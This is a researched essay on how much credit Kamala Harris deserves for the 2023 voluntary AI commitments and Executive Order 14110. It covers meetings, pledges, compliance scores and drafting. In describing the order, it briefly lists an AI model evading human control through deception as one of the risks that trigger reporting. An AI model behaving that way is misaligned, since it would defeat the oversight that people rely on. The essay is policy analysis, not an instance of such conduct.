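# Kamala Harris's role in the 2023 voluntary AI commitments and Executive Order 14110

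## Harris, the vice presidency and White House AI policy before May 2023

Kamala Harris was vice president from January 2021 to January 2025, under President Joe Biden. The Biden White House took its two best-known steps on artificial intelligence in 2023. On July 21 it announced that seven AI companies had made voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust. On October 30 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long directive to federal agencies on the same subject. Harris met the companies' chief executives, spoke at the signing and, later that week, represented the United States at an AI summit in Britain. Colleagues afterwards credited her with the idea for the commitments.

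It is harder to establish how much of this was Harris's doing. A politician can start a policy, shape its contents, or present it to the public, and people easily mistake evidence of one role for evidence of another. Harris's position as vice president makes these roles even harder to tell apart.

### What a vice president can do

The Constitution gives a vice president two duties, presiding over the Senate and standing by to succeed the president, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Vice Presidency* (2001) explains. Neither involves running any part of the executive branch. Nearly everything else depends on the president. Nicholas Katzenbach, then an assistant attorney general, wrote in the Justice Department's *Participation of the Vice President in the Affairs of the Executive Branch* (1961) that a president may give the vice president almost any task he could delegate to someone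 else, or none at all. The president must keep duties that require his own judgment, such as deciding whether to sign a bill. Katzenbach thought that even Congress could not grant a vice president power independent of the president, because the Constitution places the executive power in the president alone. The one standing exception in domestic administration was a seat on the National Security Council, which Congress had provided by law, and even there the vice president's job is to advise.

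As vice president, Harris could not sign an executive order and did not direct any agency. If she wanted the Commerce Department to write a testing standard, she had to persuade someone with the authority to order it.

Presidents have occasionally given a vice president authority over executive departments. In 1941 Franklin Roosevelt made Henry Wallace chairman of the Economic Defense Board, under an order that required departments to conform to the board's policies on international economic defense. In Katzenbach's account, this made Wallace the superior of every Cabinet officer in a variety of situations. Two years later, after Wallace had fought repeatedly with the State Department and a powerful federal lending agency, Roosevelt removed him and shut the board down. Harris had no comparable assignment on AI. *If Kamala Harris Was the Czar of Anything, It Would Be AI*, by Bhaskar Chakravorti,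 a dean at Tufts University, argued that the label fitted her but accepted that nobody had officially designated her for the role.

Modern vice presidents get their influence from proximity to the president. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Vice President and Foreign Policy* traces this to Jimmy Carter, who in the late 1970s gave Walter Mondale an office in the West Wing, full access to intelligence briefings and a private weekly lunch. A vice president's staff matter too. Dick Cheney, George W. Bush's vice president, had an unusually large team whose members spoke up in lower-level meetings between agencies, where much of the detail of policy is worked out. Biden included Harris in his daily intelligence briefings and gave her particular assignments. One of the first was the response to a surge of migrant children at the southern border. She had her own advisers in the Office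 of the Vice President, separate from the president's policy staff. She could also convene meetings and speak publicly, since chief executives and reporters come when a vice president invites them.

Private advice leaves few written records. George H. W. Bush, as Ronald Reagan's vice president, preferred to counsel Reagan alone, often over their weekly lunch. Outsiders know that he had influence partly because Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said so. Claims about Harris's role in the AI commitments rest on the same kind of testimony. It may well be accurate, but it comes from people who worked with her, some of whom spoke while she was running for president.

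### Commitments and orders

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that no law compels it to keep. The text of the July 2023 commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), describes them as "only a first step" toward binding obligations and sets no penalty for breaking them. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) identifies an indirect risk for the signatories. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair and deceptive practices, which might include publicly promising one thing and doing another.

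An executive order is a written directive from the president, most often to federal agencies. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that an order has the force of law only when it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. Agencies must then carry it out, whereas a company that ignores a voluntary pledge usually breaks no law.

Who deserves credit for an executive order depends partly on how it was written. In the usual process that Richards describes, an agency official or other executive officer writes a first draft, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) circulates it. Interested agencies then argue over the wording, commonly through at least three drafts. Justice Department lawyers check the order's legality, the White House staff secretary makes sure the relevant offices around the president agree to it, and the president decides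 whether to sign. Presidents usually don't take a direct part in the drafting, so a signature is evidence of who authorized an order but not strong evidence of who wrote it. The vice president has no formal role in this process, though her staff could plausibly comment when the White House offices review the draft.

The order's legal force did not make it more durable than the pledges. Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The pledges remained in place, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, but nobody had set up a way to monitor them. The researchers scored all 16 eventual signatories on what they had publicly disclosed by the end of 2024, and the average was 53 percent. That figure probably understates compliance somewhat, because companies got no credit for work they did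 not disclose.

### Who held which post

Four other officials are also relevant, and the White House (2023) list of participants in the May 4 meeting with AI executives gives their positions. Jeff Zients was Biden's chief of staff, and Bruce Reed was deputy chief of staff for policy. Arati Prabhakar was the president's science adviser and directed the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which coordinates science and technology policy across the agencies. Gina Raimondo was secretary of commerce and the only one of the four who ran a department. Her department included the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's technical standards body.

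None of them worked for Harris. Zients, Reed and Prabhakar held the title of assistant to the president, and Raimondo sat in Biden's Cabinet. If Harris "led" on something they also worked on, she did so by agreement with them or with Biden's backing.

### The California app agreement

Harris had more direct power earlier in her career. She was attorney general of California, the state's chief law enforcement officer, from 2011 to 2017, before she entered the US Senate. In that office, she set up a computer crime unit and launched an open-data project on criminal justice. She also worked on the privacy policies of mobile apps, and people later connected this work with AI.

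The California Online Privacy Protection Act already required commercial websites and online services to post a privacy policy if they collected personal information about Californians. Most apps had none, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Online privacy policies come under scrutiny*. Individuals or tiny firms made many of the hundreds of thousands of apps, but people downloaded them through only a handful of stores. Inside Privacy's *Mobile App Platforms Agree to Require Mobile Apps to Display Privacy Policies* recounts that Harris first brought the companies behind the stores together in August 2011, reasoning that this would be the most direct route because their platforms made up most of the market.

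Six months later, on February 22, 2012, Harris and six companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Hewlett-Packard, Microsoft and Research In Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry) adopted the California Attorney General's *Joint Statement of Principles* (2012). Facebook joined that June. The participants agreed that an app collecting personal data must conspicuously post a privacy policy where the law requires one. The companies would add a field to the app submission form for the policy or a link to it, so that users could read it in the store before downloading. They would also give users a way to report apps that broke the rules, set up a process for handling those reports, and meet again with Harris within six months.

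The promises were modest. The new field was optional, so the companies had not committed to rejecting an app if its developer left it blank. The participants also wrote that they did not intend the statement to create legally binding obligations.

The law behind the agreement was binding, however, and in October 2012 Harris began sending warning letters under it to as many as 100 app makers, starting with the most popular. The letters gave them 30 days to post a privacy policy. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Kamala D. Harris Notifies Mobile App Developers of Non-Compliance* (2012) put the possible fine at up to $2,500 for each download of an offending app. Harris had created a Privacy Enforcement and Protection Unit that July to pursue such cases.

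Harris's office thought the agreement had worked. The California Department of Justice's *Privacy on the Go* (2013) records that all the companies had reported carrying out the principles by October 2012. It also cites an outside study of popular free apps, which found that the share with a privacy policy rose between September 2011 and June 2012 from 40 to 84 percent in Apple's store and from 70 to 76 percent in Google's. The rise at Apple was large, but the study can't show how much of it the agreement caused, because it started five months before the agreement and had no comparison group. The gain at Google was small, though Google had signed the same text. A privacy policy also only discloses an app's practices. Consumer Watchdog (2012), an advocacy group, welcomed the warning letters as a significant step but complained that users still lacked adequate control over what apps collected.

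Twelve years later, during Harris's presidential campaign, FedScoop's *Harris likely to combine Biden AI policies with Silicon Valley-informed approach* presented her dealings with the AI companies as a continuation of the California strategy. In both cases, the government gathered a few companies that dominated a new market and got them to sign non-binding principles before any new law existed. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed both times. Harris could also draw on working relationships in the industry. In NOTUS's *Kamala Harris’ Ties to Silicon Valley Have Left Big Tech Hopeful*, Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, remembered her as a senator with "an open door."

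The comparison is weaker on enforcement. In California, Harris signed the app agreement herself, it helped her apply a statute that already covered the conduct, and her lawyers could sue. As vice president she had no prosecutors, and no federal law required AI companies to do most of what they would promise in July 2023.

In *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*, Harris (2023) connected AI to her earlier work. She cited her efforts as California attorney general against online scams, harassment and privacy breaches, including the privacy unit, and her part as a senator in investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election. She did not mention the app agreement. Observers have described that agreement as a template for the AI commitments, which is a reasonable inference about how she works more than a documented account of how the commitments began.

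### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The Biden White House had AI policies well before it sought commitments from companies. Brookings (2024), a Washington think tank, dates the administration's approach from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published on October 4, 2022. The Blueprint is a white paper and created no legally enforceable rights. It contains five principles for automated systems that affect people's lives, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide on medical care. These systems should be safe and effective, avoid discrimination, protect people's data, come with notice and an explanation, and give people a person to turn to when something goes wrong.

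OSTP's launch post, the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), suggested that parents could take questions from the Blueprint to school administrators, workers could cite it when arguing for better conditions, and policymakers could write its measures into law. The Columbian's *White House unveils artificial intelligence bill of rights* noted that it included no specific enforcement actions. The Blueprint came out eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it predates the burst of public attention that brought AI executives to the White House.

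Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who was OSTP's deputy director for science and society and, for part of 2022, its acting head, led the work on the Blueprint. The Center for American Progress' *CAP's Alondra Nelson Praises OMB Guidance for Agencies on Use of AI* says Nelson led its drafting, public and interagency review, and adoption. Nelson had joined that think tank by then, so it is not a neutral source, but FedScoop gives the same account and the material from 2022 is consistent with it. Nelson explains the Blueprint in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022). A launch photograph in the Computing Research Association's *White House Announces New Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) shows Nelson beside the secretary of health and the heads of the federal agencies for equal employment and consumer finance.

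There is little evidence of Harris's part in the Blueprint. Chakravorti calls her the "seniormost official behind the release" but cites no meeting, memo or instruction to support this. A vice president outranks everyone in an administration except the president, so the phrase could describe her role in almost any policy she was associated with. FedScoop credits Harris and her team with leading on the company commitments but mentions no role for her in the Blueprint. The closest corroboration comes from Lisa Gilbert of the consumer group Public Citizen, who told FedScoop that Harris "worked closely" with OSTP and others on protections for ordinary people who deal with AI. Gilbert did not tie this to any particular document. Harris may have backed the Blueprint in private, but there is no good reason to credit her with starting or writing it.

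The federal government took further steps on AI in early 2023. A White House summary from May 4 lists an AI Risk Management Framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI, and a roadmap for a national AI research resource. In February Biden signed an earlier executive order telling agencies to root out bias in their use of new technologies, including AI. In late April the Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department's civil rights division and two other agencies said in a joint statement that they would apply their existing powers to harms from AI.

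The summary attributes all this to the "Biden-Harris Administration", but the White House used that phrase for nearly everything it did, so it is not evidence that Harris was involved in any of this work. Her name appears only one other time, in connection with a meeting that same day with the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

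## From the May 2023 meeting with AI executives to the voluntary commitments

### The May 4 meeting

On May 4, 2023, Harris met four chief executives at the White House: Sundar Pichai of Google and its parent company Alphabet, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The White House listed nine other government officials as attending, including Zients, Reed, Prabhakar, Raimondo, Biden's national security adviser and the heads of his domestic and economic policy staffs. Biden dropped by and told the executives that they had to make sure their products were safe before releasing them.

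Participants discussed how open the companies should be about their systems, how to test whether those systems are safe and work as intended, and how to protect them from attackers. The July commitments covered all three subjects. Officials also asked the companies to act in line with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the government's AI Risk Management Framework. The White House did not mention any plan for written pledges in its account of the meeting, but it reported that the executives agreed more work on safeguards was necessary and promised to keep talking to the administration.

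In a separate statement that day, Harris said she had told the executives that companies have an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" to make their products safe and secure. She added that every company must obey existing law, and that she and Biden were prepared to advance new regulations and support new legislation. She ended by looking forward to "the follow through and follow up in the weeks to come." This was the closest she came at the time to publicly asking the companies for something specific, but the phrase is vague and she could have meant only more meetings.

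### Work on the pledges in June

Five weeks later, on June 9, Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023) reported that Zients had told the podcast Pod Save America that leading companies were "stepping forward with commitments that we're working on right now". Companies were asked to act voluntarily partly out of worry that regulation would move too slowly for the technology.

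*From ChatGPT to executive orders*, by CNN's Jeremy Diamond, published on June 20, is the fullest contemporary account of who was running this work. Diamond describes an Oval Office meeting in early April at which an aide had ChatGPT turn a Supreme Court ruling into a Bruce Springsteen song. Biden then told the aides present, including Zients, Reed and Prabhakar, that AI should be a top priority. Senior officials had been meeting two or three times a week since earlier that spring, and the chief of staff's office steered the effort. Several people familiar with the work credited Zients with speeding it up, and one senior official called him an "accelerator".

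A senior official also told Diamond to expect companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to announce, by July, commitments "crafted in coordination with the White House". Diamond's article mentions Harris twice, for the May meeting and for a meeting on consumer protection that she was due to hold in July.

The Hill that day quoted an official as saying that Zients "is overseeing a process to rapidly develop decisive actions" on AI, a line the White House reprinted in *President Biden Convenes Leading AI Experts and Researchers* (2023). On June 20, MeriTalk, a government technology publication, reported on a White House announcement that attributed the work on company commitments only to "White House officials", a term that could include Harris's staff but doesn't identify them.

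### The July 12 meeting

On July 12, Harris hosted ten consumer, labor and civil rights leaders in her ceremonial office, including the heads of AARP, which represents older Americans, the AFL-CIO labor federation, and Encode Justice, a youth group concerned with AI. Prabhakar and Neera Tanden, by then Biden's domestic policy adviser, joined her. According to the White House, the guests described harms that were already happening: scammers using AI to target older people, a biased algorithm that cost women job interviews, and automated trackers that pushed warehouse workers to skip breaks. They all wanted AI policy to center on the rights of workers, consumers and communities.

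One participant published what she had asked for. Alexandra Reeve Givens (2023), in *CDT CEO Joins Vice President Harris Roundtable on AI*, spoke for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. Givens warned that the excitement over generative AI, and concern about the long-term risks of very capable models, could distract from the ways AI was already affecting people. She made three requests:

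- a policy for the federal government's own use of AI, so that no agency would buy a tool without rigorous checks for safety, effectiveness, discrimination and privacy;
- directives on particular harms, such as discrimination in federally funded programs, and more resources for law enforcement to tackle AI-assisted fraud;
- immediate pressure on companies through agencies' guidance and enforcement, without waiting for Congress.

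These requests have more to do with the later executive order and the OMB memo than with the voluntary commitments, which officials had been working on for at least a month by then.

Harris's public remarks lasted about eight minutes. According to *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of July 12, 2023* (Gaynor, 2023), the notes one reporter took on behalf of the rest of the press, she said she planned to listen more than she talked, and she raised racial bias and misinformation as concerns. She called it a "false choice" to suggest that the country could either advance AI or protect consumers. This was a prepared message, since her office's background material for reporters already contained the phrase, and Givens made the same argument in the same words. The Washington Examiner's *Kamala Harris explains AI at meeting* (2023) poked fun at her definition of AI as "kind of a fancy thing" that was,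 first of all, "two letters".

### What the companies promised

On July 21 Biden announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon, Inflection and Meta had not been at the May meeting. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) sets out eight promises under three headings.

On safety, the companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks and for broader harms to society. Much of this testing is red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave. The companies also promised to share information about managing risks with each other, governments, academics and civil society.

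On security, the companies promised to invest in protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because someone who steals them can run the model without its developer's consent. They also promised to make it easier for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities.

The remaining four promises came under the heading of trust. The companies would develop ways, such as watermarks, for people to tell when content is AI-generated, and would publish reports on what their systems can and can't do and how they should and shouldn't be used. They would prioritize research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy. Finally, they would build AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

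Wang and colleagues point out that the July text covered only generative models more powerful overall than any on the market, and that it named GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models they had to surpass. A company could therefore sign without promising anything about the products it was already selling. When more companies joined in September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signing company's own best one. Under the July threshold, a company well behind the leaders might never have built a model that the pledges covered.

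Harris was not at the announcement. According to the White House transcript, Biden began speaking at 1:18 p.m. and explained that "Kamala can't be here because she's traveling to Florida". Her plane landed in Jacksonville at 2:15 p.m. (Holthaus, 2023, *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of July 21, 2023*). Biden credited her with joining him in May to meet the company leaders and with meeting civil society leaders to hear their concerns, but he did not say that the commitments had been her idea.

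Biden also said that most of the leaders from May were back in the room. *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices* (Yao, 2023) lists the seven executives who came. All four companies from the May meeting were represented again, but Amodei was the only one of their chief executives to return. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI sent other senior figures.

On September 12, Raimondo, Zients and other senior officials convened a second group, made up of Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI, the White House announced. Harris did not convene this group either. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) says that Biden and Harris both received the earlier pledges.

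### Whether the commitments were Harris's idea

The main evidence that Harris came up with the commitments is a FedScoop report that Zients told the New York Times they were her idea. FedScoop published it in the summer of 2024, when Harris was the presumptive Democratic nominee, and gave neither his exact words nor the date he spoke. Zients was very well placed to know, because his office had steered the AI work. His account is also more believable because he could have taken the credit himself. But he was chief of staff in a White House whose vice president was now running for president, so he had a reason to give her credit.

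FedScoop also cited two unnamed sources with direct knowledge of White House operations, who both said that Harris and her staff had taken a leading part in securing the commitments. One added that Harris knew the administration couldn't wait to take a first step, "mobilized the White House" to win early safety promises from the companies, and kept checking on progress. This is the most detailed description of her role, but it comes from a single person whose job and loyalties FedScoop does not disclose. Ami Fields-Meyer, a former senior policy adviser to Harris, said on the record that Harris "secured safety commitments from tech companies". Having worked for her may have biased Fields-Meyer's account, which also doesn't establish that the commitments were her idea.

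Some support for crediting Harris with the commitments came eight months before she ran for president. On November 1, 2023, during her trip to Britain, the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* said that she had convened the chief executives in May, "resulting in voluntary commitments from 15 leading AI companies". This is the strongest official credit she received in 2023, but it is generous. Only four of those 15 companies attended the May meeting, and eight of the others signed at an event that Raimondo and Zients convened.

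When the White House publicized Harris's own events in July and November, it said that she had convened the chief executives, but in its fact sheets on the commitments, it said that "the President and Vice President" had. The May 4 account supports crediting Harris, since it describes her meeting with the executives and Biden stopping by. But none of these documents identifies who first suggested asking companies for pledges.

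Fortune (2024) took a similarly limited view during the campaign, calling her meeting "a first step down a path" to the commitments.

The timing is compatible with what Zients said. Harris asked for follow-up on May 4, and by June 9 the White House was working with companies on commitments. The approach also resembled her app-privacy agreement in California. The unnamed source's description of her following up fits what officials told Politico in November 2023. They said she had pressed colleagues in June for a timeline, though for the executive order rather than the commitments. The Politico article is reprinted in the Tech Oversight Project's *Kamala Harris seizes agenda as Rishi Sunak's AI summit kicks off* (2024).

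The 2023 coverage gives Zients more of the credit for the day-to-day work. On the day of the announcement, he and Reed gave interviews for Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023). Zients said that Biden had been "deep in" on AI, and the article does not mention Harris. Her absence means little, because a short news item leaves out most of an interview. Diamond's article is better evidence, because Diamond set out to explain who was driving the administration's AI work, and people inside the administration pointed to Zients.

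These accounts are compatible if Harris proposed early pledges and kept asking about them while the chief of staff's office ran the process. That is probably the best reading, since the official who ran the process says the idea was Harris's, but it depends on recollections reported a year later. The 2023 record confirms that she led the May meeting and wanted something to come of it, but not who first proposed the pledges, who negotiated with the companies or who wrote the text.

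### Criticism and Harris's reply

The commitments drew an immediate objection that nobody could enforce them. NPR reporter Deepa Shivaram noted in Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023) that the White House had no exact outline for holding companies to their word. Zients told NPR that the administration would "use every lever that we have in the federal government to enforce these commitments", but he also said in the interview that legislation was needed and called the pledges "just a start".

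Some of the pledges also called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology, as O'Brien and Miller (2023) observed in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements*. (A later voluntary accord, which President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed in September 2026, provides for independent external auditors, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding".) James Steyer, who runs the children's media group Common Sense Media, told O'Brien and Miller that many tech companies had a history of not living up to voluntary pledges.

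Other critics objected to who shaped the commitments. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, told NPR that companies with a financial stake in AI should be part of the conversation but "should not be leading" it. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, thought established firms could shape the rules to suit themselves while newcomers had no say. Harris had heard from people without a profit motive at her July 12 meeting, but they did not get to negotiate pledges of their own.

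Harris largely accepted the point about enforcement. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, delivered in London on November 1, Harris (2023) called the commitments "an initial step toward a safer AI future with more to come" and stressed that they were a minimum baseline. She said that without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers' wellbeing, the safety of communities and the stability of democracies. She called for legislation and pointed out that existing consumer protection and privacy laws already applied to AI companies. She said that "President Biden and I" had engaged with the companies, and did not claim to have started the effort alone.

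### How far the companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues provide the most thorough check on what the companies did next. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. One indicator is whether a company limits access to its model weights to staff who need it. Two researchers separately checked each company's public disclosures against every indicator and agreed about 76 percent of the time. The whole team then settled the disagreements, many of which came from vague wording in the commitments.

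Scores varied widely around the 53 percent average. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple came last at 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff at the end of 2024. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45. The first group had slightly longer to publish evidence, but both had more than 15 months, and the researchers suspect that the commitments suited the first group's businesses better. Some of the later signatories largely do not develop their own models, so a promise to guard model weights made less sense for them.

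Performance also varied widely between promises. Every company reported what its systems could do, which also helps to market them. The average score for securing model weights was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. These low scores are especially hard to interpret, because a company may have good security and good reasons not to describe it. Secrecy is harder to justify for the promise to help outsiders report vulnerabilities, where the average was 34 percent, because a program that pays people to report flaws works only if they know it exists.

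Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. They were also the only two that could show red-teaming across all the risks the commitments listed.

The highest average score, 92 percent, was for labeling AI-generated audio and images, but it overstates the companies' performance because half of the signatories did not make audio or image models and received the points automatically. The eight that did make such models still averaged 84 percent.

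Some scoring was lenient in other ways. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organizations, even though the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation. The scores also don't measure how much the pledges changed what companies did, since a company that tested its models before July 2023 would get the same points as one that started because of its pledge.

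## The October 2023 order: what Harris said at the signing and who shaped the text

### What the order required

In July, the companies had pledged to test their most powerful models and protect the models' weights. Executive Order 14110 made part of this a legal duty by requiring developers of such models to tell the government what they were doing on both. The full text, the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), runs to 39 pages and consists mostly of instructions to federal agencies, usually with deadlines of a year or less.

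Section 4.2 contains the reporting duty. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. Within 90 days, the secretary of commerce had to require reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to. The order defined this as a broadly trained model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that is very good at tasks posing a serious security risk or that someone could easily modify to be. Its examples were helping non-experts make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. Companies had to report on:

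- their training of such models and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they secured them;
- how the models performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to make them safer.

A developer can't easily know in advance what a model will be able to do, so the order also set a provisional threshold that was simpler to check. Until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. At exactly that speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to reach the 10²⁶ threshold.

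The rest of the order was much broader. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had to write guidelines for red-teaming, and OSTP had to set up a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Other sections covered visas for AI experts, the effects of AI on workers, discrimination, patient safety and the government's own use of AI. The order's definition of "agency" left out independent regulators, so Biden only "encouraged" bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission to act.

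The reporting duty in Section 4.2 was weaker than Biden's description of it at the signing. He said that the order would make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe before allowing them to be used, and share "rigorous independent test results". *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) summarizes the section as a mandate to report. The section set no safety standard for models to meet, did not require outsiders to run the tests and gave the government no power to block a release, so a company could have reported an alarming result and released the model anyway without violating the section.

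### Harris's remarks at the signing

Harris spoke first at the ceremony in the East Room and introduced Biden. According to the White House transcript, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), she began by saying that officials, companies and civil society shared "a moral, ethical, and societal duty" to protect people from AI's potential harms and make sure everyone can enjoy its benefits. She had told the chief executives much the same in May, but this time she applied the duty to more groups and left out the word "legal", a slightly odd omission given that Biden was creating legal obligations that day.

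She then said that before generative AI captured the world's attention, "President Biden and I convened leaders from across our country" to address threats such as algorithmic discrimination, privacy violations and deepfakes, and that this work resulted in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. This is a generous account of her part in the work, which Alondra Nelson had led.

Harris then said that she and Biden had had "extensive engagement" with the leading AI firms, to help ensure that the private sector committed to the Blueprint's principles and to establish a baseline of responsible practices. The voluntary commitments fit the second aim better than the first. For example, the companies had promised research on bias and privacy, but had not promised that people could turn to a human when an automated system failed them.

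Harris presented the administration's domestic actions as a model for other countries, because AI developed in one nation can affect billions of people elsewhere. She would leave for Britain the next day to represent the United States at the AI summit. She said the American delegation would work with allies there to apply existing international rules and, where necessary, build support for new ones. She added that American companies led the world in AI innovation and that only America could build a global consensus in this way.

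Harris closed by praising Biden as a leader with vision, ambition and courage. She cited new technology hubs in 31 communities, the expansion of the semiconductor industry and his spending on climate. Biden raised his eyebrows when she mentioned his leadership, and the audience laughed. He joked that he would remind her of it.

Harris described all the past policy work she mentioned as joint work with Biden, and used "I" only for her beliefs, her travel plans and the honor of introducing him. She did not mention the executive order or describe any of its provisions. A vice president introducing the president would be unlikely to claim credit for what he is about to sign, so the speech is not evidence either way on whether she helped shape the order.

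Biden thanked Harris warmly but in general terms, for "your leadership on this issue" and for protecting people from harm and promoting responsible innovation throughout her career. He also said that the two of them had met a range of experts. He similarly called Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, "a real leader on this", though Schumer was working on legislation, not the order. Biden was more specific about outside advocates, saying that the order's civil rights measures had come about "with the help of civil rights leaders here today".

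### The White House AI Council

The order mentions Harris or her office only once, in Section 12, which created the White House AI Council to coordinate agencies' work on AI, including the tasks in the order. The section listed 28 members besides the chair, one of whom was the vice president's chief of staff. Harris herself was not a member.

Biden made Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff for policy, chair of the council. Under the order, Reed and the national security adviser would also oversee the drafting of a separate memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI. Reed would also convene a task force to speed up the hiring of AI specialists across the government.

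Harris chaired another White House policy body, the National Space Council, as Axios noted in 2024, but Biden's White House did not put its AI council under the vice president. Still, section 12 is much better evidence of who would carry out the order than of who wrote it. Her chief of staff's seat on the council gave Harris's office a regular way to hear about the work and comment on it, but only after the signing.

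### Who worked on the draft

The fullest account of the drafting, *Biden signing new AI order* by Associated Press reporters Boak and O'Brien (2023), puts Biden at the center. Zients recalled Biden telling him that the government had to move as fast as the technology, if not faster. Biden's Cabinet and his science advisory council each discussed AI at two meetings. On the Thursday before the signing, Biden and his aides reviewed and finalized the order in an Oval Office meeting that was scheduled for 30 minutes and took 70. Boak and O'Brien also report that fake images and cloned voices led him to stress labeling AI-generated content, and that he wanted to stop scammers from imitating older people's relatives.

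Boak and O'Brien mention Harris only to say that she planned to attend the British summit. Their named White House sources, Zients and Reed, worked for Biden and had good reason to portray him as in charge, so the article could easily understate what others did. But it details who met whom, and does not mention Harris at any of those meetings.

Arati Prabhakar, the science adviser, helped get Biden's attention. Levy (2024), in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, describes her taking a laptop into the Oval Office in March 2023 to show him what the technology could do. Other accounts put a demonstration of ChatGPT for Biden in April, which may be the same event. Besides giving her office the DNA screening framework, the order made the OSTP director vice chair of a second council, on agencies' own use of AI, and had the director help OMB write the rules for that use.

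Former president Barack Obama was also involved. Landers and Barr (2023), in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, reported for ABC News that Obama had met industry leaders, advocates, academics and members of Congress, and had discussed AI with Biden over lunch in June. Zients called his advice "critical" to the administration's strategy. According to the Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months*, Obama joined several conversations with Zients, Reed and others at Biden's request. Aides told ABC that Obama had helped draft the policy, but their examples were of meetings and advice, not the wording of the order. Landers and Barr also report that the Commerce and Homeland Security departments led on the national security recommendations, but they do not mention Harris.

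Elizabeth Kelly received unusually specific credit for the order's contents. Kelly worked on technology policy at the National Economic Council, part of the president's staff, before becoming director of the government's new AI Safety Institute. In announcing that appointment, the Department of Commerce called Kelly "a driving force behind the domestic components of the AI executive order". A fuller version of the statement in TIME lists these components as promoting competition, protecting privacy and supporting workers and consumers. An administration official told TIME that Kelly had been involved in developing the order from the beginning. Appointment announcements always flatter, but this one credits Kelly for work on many of the issues about which Harris had been most vocal.

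### Pressure from outside groups

Labor and civil rights groups put significant pressure on the White House to address AI's existing harms, Boak and O'Brien report. Some of that pressure was directed at Harris. On August 3, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wrote to her and copied in Zients, Prabhakar, Tanden and Harris's chief of staff, Lorraine Voles. In the letter, *Centering Equity, Safety, and Non-Discrimination in an Executive Order on AI* (2023), the ACLU asked the White House to make the Blueprint's principles binding. Four days later, a group of civil rights and technology organizations urged Biden and Harris to include testing for discrimination in the order, in Upturn's *Letter to the Biden-Harris Administration on their forthcoming AI Executive Order* (2023).

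The ACLU's letter is detailed enough to compare with the final text.

| What the ACLU asked for | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Apply the Blueprint's principles to federal agencies' own use of AI | Told OMB to require minimum safeguards, some of them taken from the Blueprint, for uses that affect people's rights or safety |
| Make civil rights agencies plan how to enforce existing law against discriminatory AI | Told the attorney general to coordinate enforcement and have the heads of civil rights offices meet within 90 days |
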